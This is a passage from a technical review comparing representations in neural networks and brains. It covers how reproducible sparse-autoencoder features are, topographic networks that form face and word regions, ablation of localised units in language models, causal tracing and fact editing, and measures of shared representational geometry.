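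Liu measured the agreement by matching each feature to its closest counterpart and averaging the cosine similarities. This average kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73. Random dictionaries would score about 0.30, because the activations have only 128 dimensions. In a layer of Pythia-410M, the agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for every dictionary size Liu tried, if training was long enough. This suggests that some of the lower overlap in large dictionaries comes from stopping training too early.

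*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found the same delay. Decoder similarity could still be within 1.5% of the random level when reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training raised it, but the overlap in which inputs activated the features improved more slowly. High decoder similarity can also be temporary. When Liu restarted features that had stopped responding, a common repair, the similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of SAEs without the repair.

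Too little training might also explain the low overlap in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), where SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 1.1–3.9% of their features. The paper attributes this to large dictionaries, which allow many equivalent codes. But its dictionaries are only eight times as wide as the activations, and Paulo and Belrose found much higher overlap on Pythia with dictionaries about 43 times as wide as the activations.

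More data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, the shares were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
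| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token. The reconstructions were close to those of the reference SAE at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million.

These SAEs may have shared a seed, and so started from the same random weights, which would make their features more likely to match. In two of three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same number in both dictionaries, such as 2782. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one seed for its whole public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, which probably contributed to an earlier finding that features match well between neighbouring layers.

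More training does not seem to remove the differences entirely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, although the stable share was still rising slowly. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), none of 200 SAEs trained on artificial data recovered the complete true dictionary, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. The learned feature closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it.

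Researchers who can train several SAEs can combine their features into a more stable SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features.

### SAEs of separately trained models

Two separately trained models have different coordinates in their residual streams, so researchers can't simply compare the directions in the two dictionaries.

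In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) first paired features from two models by the correlation of their activations on the same text, as researchers do with units. They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. One of their measures was RSA, the comparison of distances described in the first section, applied to features instead of pictures or words. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close in one model's dictionary, their counterparts should be close in the other's.

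Lan and colleagues compared several pairs of language models, including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. As a baseline, they shuffled which features were paired and recalculated the scores. The real feature pairs scored higher in the middle layers, and they concluded that the models' feature spaces are similar even if the individual features differ. For groups of related features, such as those for emotions, they added a second baseline of random groups of the same size.

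The result applies to a selected part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens. In the main analysis, they also removed cases where several features had the same partner. They had reason to expect some features to have no counterpart, but the filters also raised the scores. The remaining features scored higher than shuffled pairs, which shows that they have some common arrangement but does not show that most of the two dictionaries agree.

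*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) extended such comparisons to models of different designs, using SAEs to compare transformers with Mamba, another type of language model. In 2026, an independent researcher compared nine versions of Pythia-70M, which share a design but were trained from different seeds. The results appeared on LessWrong in *Features of SAEs are universal*, whose full title continues "but only up to an unknown random rotation".

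The researcher trained an SAE on one version and applied it to the activations of the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. The researcher then calculated the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations for the same text, much as hyperalignment aligns the brain activity of two people watching the same film. With this rotation, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variation. The rotations looked random, as expected if the coordinates of the residual stream are largely arbitrary.

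This is good evidence that the two models' activations have a similar overall shape, but weaker evidence that they contain the same features. In the post's control, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94–98%, so a high score after rotation may require little more than the right amount of variation in each direction.

The post's other evidence is hard to reconcile with its main result. Before any rotation, the cosine similarity between a feature in one model's SAE and its closest match in the other's averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the closest matches should reach only about 0.2 in 512 dimensions. The high similarities could have come from training both SAEs with the same seed, if training changed their directions little. It would be more informative to train the SAEs from independent seeds, rotate one model's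 features into the other's space, and then match them one by one. Comparing the resulting overlap with that of two SAEs trained on the same model would show how much of the difference comes from retraining the model.

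## Networks whose units are laid out on a sheet

The units in a layer of a standard network have no distances between them, but researchers can add distances by giving each unit coordinates on a flat sheet and training neighbouring units to respond alike. They use these topographic networks to test why brains have regions. The networks have no genes and no fibre bundles laid down before birth, so if a face region forms in one, neither can be necessary for a region to form, though they may still determine where it lies.

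### A loss that depends on distance

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, started from ResNet-18, a common image network, and placed the units of eight of its layers on eight square sheets. The last sheet holds 25,088 units and is 7 centimetres wide, to match the part of human visual cortex that contains the face area. Training minimised

L = L_task + Σₖ α·SLₖ

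The task loss, L_task, comes from a method called SimCLR, which needs no labels. The network receives two altered versions of each photograph and learns to give them similar outputs, while keeping the outputs for different photographs apart. The spatial loss of layer k is

SL = 1 − corr(r, p), where p = 1/(d + 1)

For each pair of units in a neighbourhood, r is the correlation between their responses and d is their distance on the sheet. The loss ranges from 0 to 2 and is low when units close together respond more alike than units far apart. The weight α was 0.25 in every layer.

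For example, four units might sit in a row, 1 millimetre apart. F1 and F2 respond to faces, and S1 and S2 respond to scenes. The correlation is 0.8 within each of these two pairs and 0 between units from different pairs. For distances of 1, 2 and 3 millimetres, p is 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25.

| Order on the sheet | Correlation between r and p | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, S1, S2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
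| F1, S1, F2, S2 | −0.49 | 1.49 |
| S2, S1, F2, F1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Grouping the units by category lowers the loss, and it makes no difference whether the faces are on the left or the right.

Training changes what each unit responds to by changing its weights, but it never moves the unit. If the units start in the alternating order, for example, S1 could become a face unit and F2 a scene unit.

ResNet-18 makes this harder because it applies the same weights at every position in the picture. Changing one unit's weights therefore changes many other units across the sheet, and in most layouts no set of weights could make every neighbourhood smooth. Margalit and colleagues solved this by preparing the layout in advance. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and placed units near each other if they receive input from the same part of the picture. Within small neighbourhoods, they then swapped random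 pairs of units and undid any swap that made neighbours respond less alike to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, replaced all the weights with new random ones and trained the network with both losses. The layout fixes which part of the picture each spot receives, but the new weights start with no information about faces.

### The maps that form

In an early layer, neighbouring units came to prefer edges of similar orientation. The preferred orientation rotated around certain points, called pinwheels, as it does in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. On a comparable scale, the network had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels, while monkeys have about 3.1.

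In the last layer, units selective for faces, bodies, written characters and places formed patches. The number and size of these patches did not differ significantly from those in scans of eight people. Face units tended to lie among body units and away from place units, as in the brain. Networks trained without the spatial loss had no patches. But the topographic network also had patches for objects, which the people lacked, and its large place patch lay between face patches, unlike in the human brain.

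The match in number and size is weaker evidence than it appears, because Margalit and colleagues chose the value of α that made the maps most like the brain's. They also smoothed the network's map and then used a lower threshold for selectivity in units than in voxels.

The spatial loss lowered performance slightly. A simple classifier trained on the network's outputs named the object in a photograph correctly 43.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% for networks trained on the task alone.

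The spatial loss also changed what single units respond to. When the researchers predicted brain activity from weighted sums of units, which tests for a matching subspace, networks with and without the spatial loss did about equally well. The topographic network did substantially better when they paired each unit with a single voxel, which tests for matching units.

### Wiring cost

Long fibres take more resources for a brain to build and maintain than short ones. Software has no such constraint, so the spatial loss substitutes for it. Brain cells that respond to the same things often send signals to the same places, so they can share a short bundle of fibres if they lie together.

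Margalit and colleagues tested whether their network would need less wiring, even though its training did not measure wiring. For a given picture, they took the most active 1% of units in two successive late layers. They added imaginary fibres between the layers until the active units in the earlier layer were, on average, within 10 millimetres of the start of a fibre. Clustered activity needs fewer fibres. Total fibre length and accuracy both fell as α rose. The maps were most like the brain's when α was between 0.1 and 0.25, where the network needed somewhat less wiring and lost little accuracy.

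This fits the idea that the cortex balances performance against wiring, but the estimate leaves out connections within a layer, which the network lacks and the cortex has in great numbers. The researchers also had to assume how the separate sheets lie relative to each other, so they averaged over four possibilities.

Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness*, object that rewarding neighbouring units for similar activations has no biological basis, and propose rewarding them for similar weights instead. Topographic layouts may save energy as well as wiring. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* describes topographic networks that don't share weights across positions in the image. These networks also developed smooth maps for orientation and category, and they used little energy.

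### Verbs and nouns on a grid

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a language model similar to GPT-2 small. Each layer has two parts, one that passes information between words and one that processes each word separately. Each part puts out 784 numbers, which the researchers arranged on a 28-by-28 grid. They halved the spatial loss, so that it ranges from 0 to 1, and gave it a weight of 2.5. They also shuffled the grid positions separately for each layer. Otherwise, the model lowered the loss by passing the same pattern up through every layer.

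The model learned only to predict the next word, but units that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words formed several clusters. Most of these clusters responded similarly to one another when given other kinds of word strings, as the language regions of the human brain do. Unlike those regions, the clusters did not respond more to sentences than to unconnected words. The same model without the spatial loss also failed to match the brain in this respect, so the topography probably isn't the cause.

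Rathi and colleagues then compared the model with scans of 22 people who had listened to verbs and nouns. They measured clustering with Moran's I, which compares each unit's preference with those of its immediate neighbours. It is close to 0 for a random arrangement and close to 1 for large, uniform patches. Since a voxel averages over many cells, they also calculated Moran's I after blurring the model's activations. The table includes *Topoformer* (2025), a language model that limits some of its units to connections with nearby units instead of using a spatial loss.

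| | Moran's I, single units | Moran's I, after blurring |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same design without spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The human cortex scored 0.96. That score comes from a map averaged over the whole group, and averaging makes a map smoother, so a single person's map would probably score lower.

The spatial loss again lowered performance slightly, though not on every test. TopoLM scored 0.71 on a test of grammar, compared with 0.76 for the model without the spatial loss. At predicting brain activity, TopoLM scored 0.78 and the other model 0.80. TopoLM did better on a set of language tasks for which both models received extra training, scoring 0.68 against 0.65.

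### One sheet for sight, sound and language

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) laid out a whole model on one sheet. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an already trained model that accepts video, sound and text, and placed its vision layers next to its audio layers, with the language layers above them. They then trained the model further on about 4,500 videos, with one loss for matching its original outputs and another for spatial smoothness.

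A face region formed in the model's vision part. Its average responses to ten categories of video correlated at 0.88 with those of the human fusiform face area. The scene and word regions matched their human counterparts less well, at 0.63 and 0.61, and neither correlation was statistically significant. When the researchers suppressed the 10% of vision units most selective for faces, the model almost entirely stopped identifying faces, while its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects changed little. The model therefore relied on these units to identify faces.

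AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the spatial loss did not measurably reduce their model's performance. The model answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a test that combines pictures, sound and text, compared with 43.7% for a version trained without the spatial loss. Both versions got their abilities from the same finished model, so this doesn't show that the spatial loss would also leave performance intact in a model trained from scratch.

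Narrower categories may cluster much less than faces do. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) examined the 16 units that best represented each of 20 picture classes in networks from three seeds. With a spatial weight of 1, these units lay only 6.1% closer together than in ordinary networks. Interventions on them had more effect, with an average score of 2.79 compared with 1.68 in ordinary networks, but the difference was not significant over the three seeds (p = 0.082). It was highly significant when the researchers counted every class in every network as a separate case, but classes within one network aren't independent.

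### What smoothness alone can produce

If some units respond to faces and neighbouring units respond alike, face patches are almost bound to appear. A map with patches might therefore resemble the brain's only because both are smooth. In Rathi and colleagues' control, blurring alone raised the clustering of the ordinary model from 0.11 to 0.60. Topoformer has a similar problem. It scored higher than TopoLM, but only about 11% of its units distinguished verbs from nouns significantly, so most of its smooth map had little to do with the two word classes.

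Category regions can appear on a sheet even if the network was trained without a spatial loss. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, took the representations of an already trained image network and laid them out smoothly on a sheet. Regions for faces and scenes appeared, along with larger zones for living and non-living things and for big and small objects. They see this as support for the view that the regions in visual cortex are parts of one smooth map, not separately specified modules. Similarly, AlKhamissi and colleagues' control model, trained without the spatial loss, reproduced the human response profiles about as well as the model trained with it. The units must therefore have acquired their preferences from ordinary training, while the spatial loss grouped units with similar preferences together.

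However, a smooth map can still differ from human cortex in its details. When Margalit and colleagues laid out a trained network's responses with a method similar to Doshi and Konkle's, the map was smoother than human cortex and its patches were too large. When they trained their topographic network on noise or simple artificial patterns, it developed maps like those of early visual cortex but not like those of higher areas. Category patches therefore depend on natural pictures as well as on the spatial loss. A third control, trained on category labels instead of with SimCLR, formed no patches. But its face map was also much less smooth (0.09 instead of 0.44), so we can't tell from it what a smooth map would look like under a different task.

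The best evidence against the objection comes from predictions that smoothness doesn't explain. TopoLM's verb and noun units clustered strongly for concrete words such as "knit" and "goose" (0.80) but only weakly for abstract ones such as "heal" and "clue" (0.23). An earlier fMRI study had likewise found separate responses to verbs and nouns only for concrete words. The networks in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* were also significantly better than control networks at predicting where in a picture people recognise objects best.

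Another demanding test would be whether a network's neighbouring regions are in the same order as the brain's, since a smooth map could still put hands next to houses. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that responses to bodies, hands, tools and graspable objects overlap along one axis of the left visual cortex.

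### Whether a region returns to the same spot

The face area lies on the same fold of the brain in nearly everyone, so a full explanation has to cover its position as well as its existence. Margalit and colleagues trained their network from five random seeds, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far a patch moves from one seed to the next. The team did not quantify the arrangement of patches, because it is hard to match coordinates on the sheet with coordinates in the brain. In people, for example, the face patches lie further from the midline than the place patches, but the network shows no such order. Comparing sheets from different seeds would be easier, since they all have the same shape.

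The spatial loss depends only on distances between units, so it gives no reason to expect a patch in the same spot. A layer of 100 hidden units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, all equivalent in an ordinary network. On a 10-by-10 grid with a spatial loss, only eight of them keep every distance the same. These are the four quarter turns, each with or without a mirror reflection, and they still allow the face patch to be in any of the four corners. Many other layouts have nearly the same loss. Sliding a patch a few units in any direction changes distances only near the edges, and two patches of similar size might trade places.

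Something other than the spatial loss has to fix the map's orientation. The layout of the input can partly do this. Each spot on Margalit and colleagues' sheets receives input from a fixed part of the picture, so an upside-down map would not be equivalent to the original. Left and right are harder to tell apart, since a mirrored photograph usually looks as natural as the original. If the central place patch with faces on either side recurs in all five seeds, the input or the starting layout must have helped to fix its position.

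*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* similarly argues that in real brains, experience creates the regions for categories, but existing retinal maps and the connections between them determine where those regions lie. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports that in monkeys, how quickly a visual feature changes across the cortex of the temporal lobe depends on direction. A loss based on distance does not capture this dependence.

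Fixed long-range connections could also help determine where a region forms, as the earlier findings on the word area suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues' sheet has a crude version of this, because they decided in advance where the vision, audio and language parts would go. A face region in the vision part is therefore always in the same broad area. Its position within that part might also recur if they repeated the training, because each run would start from the same finished model, with its units in almost the same places, much as fine-tuned copies keep their unit numbers. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that their model lacks some features of the brain's visual maps because it has no anatomical markers.

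For now, researchers who want to use a topographic network to study a particular brain have to work out which sites on the network's sheet correspond to which places in that brain. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) matched sites on the sheet to electrodes using a monkey's responses to 4,000 images, recorded a few days before each session of electrical stimulation. To find out what fixes a region's position, one could train the same network from many random seeds, measure how much the centre of its face patch varies, and then add one anchor at a time, such as permanent connections from one edge of the sheet to a language network.

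## Removing and editing what has been located in a language model

Researchers suppressed the face-selective units of a topographic model and showed that it relied on them to identify faces. They can run the same kind of test on a standard language model, even though its units don't form patches. They find the units that respond most to a given kind of input, wherever they are, then remove them and see what the model can no longer do.

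### A language localiser for language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a localiser that neuroscientists use to find the language regions of a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the numbers each layer passes to the next. For every unit, they divided the difference between its average responses to sentences and to non-words by the uncertainty of that difference. They called the 1% of units with the highest values the model's language network. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, that is about 1,310 units out of 131,072.

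Researchers looked for language units in 18 models and removed them in ten. Without these units, Mistral-7B could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" and mostly repeated the word "fool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing the same number of randomly chosen units. Across the ten models, removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three sets of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. The models became much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, but lost less of their ability to tell whether a passage answers a question.

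The random units may not be a fair comparison, though. The units in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary. The stream carries each coordinate from layer to layer, so a coordinate that separates sentences from non-words may count as a language unit in many layers. Removing it from all of them would block it through much of the model, while a random selection usually removes a given coordinate from at most one layer. A stricter control would remove each random coordinate from as many layers as the language coordinates.

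### Reasoning and social thought

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localisers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network, in the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, becomes more active as a task gets harder, so its localiser contrasts hard and easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe. Its localiser contrasts ten stories in which someone has a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

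These localisers worked much less consistently. Of the ten models tested, only three showed signs of specialised reasoning units and only four showed signs of specialised social units. Phi-3.5-Mini was among the three for reasoning but showed no effect for social thought. The researchers tested models with at most 13 billion parameters and suggested that larger ones might be more specialised.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested whether localisers find the units that a model relies on for a task. They used 11 language models and five models that also accept pictures, with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the 1% of units that the localisers ranked highest did no more harm than removing random units. On a mathematics test, removing the *least* active units did significantly more harm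 than either. On all three social tests, removing the units found by the mathematics localiser did more harm than removing those found by the social localiser.

The odd result with the least active units may have arisen because a coordinate of the residual stream can be negative. The "lowest" activations may then be large negative numbers, and setting these to zero greatly changes the model's calculations. Jamaa and colleagues themselves suspect that their localisers used too narrow a range of material and that a whole layer's output is too coarse a place to look.

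### Choosing units by their effect

A unit can respond strongly to hard arithmetic without influencing the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, therefore selected units by their estimated effect on the answer. They used the hidden units inside each layer, where the nonlinearity gives single units a meaning, and compared pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A unit's score is

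(z₁ − z₂) · g

where z₁ and z₂ are its activations for the two problems, and g is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the activation rises by one. If a unit has activations of 3 and 1, and g is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A unit that responds equally to both problems scores 0, however active it is.

The researchers did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of units and replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, then measured accuracy on every other task:

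| Units removed | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% for pairs of tasks within a domain and 2.5% for pairs across domains. The first figure mostly reflects formal reasoning, which had 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. Averaging the four rows equally gives 19.1%. Social reasoning shows the smallest effect, which fits the trouble earlier studies had finding social units.

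Tasks from the same domain often share words as well as a kind of reasoning, so the groups might only reflect vocabulary. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of physical and social words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This makes vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the divisions between kinds of reasoning in the newer models, although GPT-2 differs from them in many other ways.

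The pattern of which tasks share units was very similar across the six models. Agreement between models (Kendall's τ) was 0.70, where 1 means that ranking all pairs of tasks by overlap gives the same order in two models. Ignoring ties, if tasks A and B overlap more than C and D in one model, they also do in another about 85% of the time. This is closest to the "same geometry" level of the scale, with tasks in place of pictures or words. The study didn't look for units with counterparts in another model. Depth doesn't distinguish the four domains much, because units for all of them were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though language also had many in the early ones.

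Narrower functions can share units too. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared subject–verb agreement (the rule behind "the key is" and "the keys are") in 57 languages. Languages with similar grammar shared more of the units involved.

### What damage can show

AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that people with damage confined to the brain's language regions can often still calculate, reason and work out what others believe, but a language model without its language units fails at all of these because it can no longer process the question. In an article from EPFL, his Swiss university, AlKhamissi suggests testing whether models that accept pictures could still identify objects or do mathematics after losing these units.

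The same problem affects any study that relies on damage. Damage can show that a part is needed for a task even if it only delivers the input or carries out the response. For example, cutting the optic nerves stops a person from recognising faces by sight, although the optic nerves don't store faces. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs task A but not task B, while damage to another part does the reverse. If both tasks use the same kind of input and response, a general failure to take in the input or produce the response can't explain this pattern.

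Han and colleagues' table shows this pattern for language and formal reasoning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that removing language units ruins everything, because the two studies chose their units differently. The earlier study compared sentences with non-words, which can pick out anything needed to read a sentence. Han and colleagues compared phrases like "the key is" and "the keys are", which picks out mainly the units that handle grammatical number, and a model may well do arithmetic without them. They also removed only 0.1% of the units, instead of 1%.

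A removal that causes no damage is also hard to interpret, because a spare copy may have taken over, as in the small network in the first section. Brains also have time to recover. Han and colleagues cite people who had a whole hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy and still developed close-to-normal abilities. The missing hemisphere would probably have contributed much to those abilities had it stayed in place. Researchers can prevent such recovery in an artificial network by testing it immediately after removing the units, with no further training.

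How researchers remove a unit can also matter. If a unit's activation is never zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never normally receive, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the activation with its value from a similar problem reduces this risk. Han and colleagues got similar results with zeros and with average values, so the method of removal seems to matter little for their main finding.

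### Tracing one fact

To locate a fact instead of an ability, researchers can damage the input and see which part of the model's normal activity repairs the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used this method, called causal tracing, on language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which requires three kinds of run:

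1. The model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save all its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" at the input. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. They repeat the noisy run, but at one word and in a few neighbouring layers they put back the activations saved from the normal run. They then measure how far the probability recovers.

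They repeat the third step for every word and depth. The tracing effect, as a share of what the noise destroyed, is

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, for example, the effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.54.

Meng and colleagues found that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each word separately, play a central role at the last word of the subject ("Needle" in "Space Needle"). They developed ROME, a method that changes one matrix of weights in one of these layers to make the model give a different answer, such as a false location for the Space Needle. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm where the fact was located in the model.

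Even a successful edit changes less than one might expect if a fact were stored in one place. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Editing where the fact doesn't seem to be

If a model stores a fact in certain layers, an edit should work best in those layers. Hase and colleagues tested this separately for each of 652 facts learned by GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Many of the facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that Meng and colleagues' methods usually edit.

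They measured an edit's success by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between success and tracing effect was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

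These figures probably make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most layers had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy input, the task most like tracing.

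Both findings can be correct because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Suppose that layers 14 to 18 together add 4 to the score for "Seattle", and nothing adds to the score for "Paris". An edit in layer 6 that adds 6 to the score for "Paris" changes the answer, even though the later layers still add 4 to the score for "Seattle". Tracing finds where the model normally carries the information, which need not be where an edit can override it. Hase and colleagues summarise their explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They present this as a hypothesis, and a surprising one, since a transformer's layers depend on one another and can't be freely swapped.

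Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem when studying truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method picks the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those activations towards the true side. This made the model's answers more truthful, while shifting 16 random heads in the same way often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this suggests that the model represents truthfulness in the 16 chosen heads.

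Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With these stronger edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits were each as effective as fine-tuning across all the layers. None of those five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If the same share held for the whole model, editing any one of about 200 heads would be as effective as fine-tuning.

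The random heads therefore failed in the earlier comparison because the edit was poor, not because they were in the wrong place. Training an edit can also make a head do something it didn't do before, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model normally uses that head for the task. To test whether the model already relies on a head, researchers need to remove it or restore its normal activity. An edit to that head should at least work better than an equally well-designed edit elsewhere.

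### Units for "dog" and "animal"

Some of the most orderly findings about concepts in language models still rest on observation alone. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for "expert neurons", units whose activation indicates whether a text is about a certain concept. For each concept, they used 400 sentences that contained it and 1,000 about other concepts. They ranked the sentences by how strongly they activated a unit, and scored the unit by how consistently the 400 ranked at the top. A perfect unit scores 1, and one unrelated to the concept scores about 0.29 (400/1,400). In the main analysis, they counted every unit that scored above 0.5 as an expert.

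They measured the similarity of two concepts by dividing the number of experts the concepts share by the number that belong to either. If "dog" has 100 experts and "cat" has 80, and they share 60, the similarity is 60/120 = 0.5. In three Pythia models of different sizes, these values correlated at 0.70 to 0.79 with people's similarity judgements for 1,000 pairs of words. People's judgements correlated with one another at 0.84. Similarities between the words' vectors in the last layer correlated with people's judgements at 0.25 at most.

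Words in a category also shared experts with the category's name. In the largest model, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". In the other nine categories, the share ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. When the researchers matched category names with the wrong words, the share was never above 15%.

Part of this order may come from the sentences. A text about animals is likely to mention dogs or cats, so a unit that detects only the word "dog" could also help identify texts about animals. Comparing against the mismatched categories can't rule this out, because texts about animals rarely mention socks or jackets. Texts that use "animal" without naming a particular animal would be a better test.

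A unit's accuracy at identifying a concept also does not show that the model uses it for that purpose. For example, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle predicted the activity of one person's fusiform face area from a layer of AlexNet in two ways, which were about equally accurate. For each prediction, they removed the 1% of units that mattered most to it and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of 1,000 categories. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. One removal impaired recognition of several categories whose pictures often include faces, such as trombones, while the other impaired recognition of categories such as container ships.

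Fedzechkina and colleagues considered activating the expert units that "animal" and "dog" share, to see what text the model would then generate. They decided against it because the result depends on how many units are activated, and they had no clear prediction to test. Removing the shared units might be more informative. If they represent the broader category "animal", the model should become worse at classifying a horse as an animal, but not at classifying a sock as clothing.

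## Similar geometry in different models, and in models and brains

Fedzechkina and colleagues compared which concepts language models and people treat as similar, regardless of where the units lie. This is the fifth level of the scale, "same geometry". It allows comparisons between systems that have little else in common, such as a network trained on photographs and one trained on text.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest claim about such systems. It proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different kinds of shadow of the same world.

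### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were the same. The score is the average share:

s = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of neighbours, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the sets of neighbours of item i in the two models.

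A vision model might place five items on a line, with the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the bus at 8 and the car at 10. A language model might have the same layout, but with the cat and the horse swapped. In this example, each item's neighbours are the two items closest to it.

| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
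| cat | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| dog | cat, horse | horse, cat | 1 |
| horse | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| bus | car, horse | car, cat | 0.5 |
| car | bus, horse | bus, cat | 0.5 |

The score is 4/5 = 0.8, but two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average. A score of 0.8 is also easy to reach here, because any two models that keep the animals together and the vehicles together will reach it, even if they disagree about everything else.

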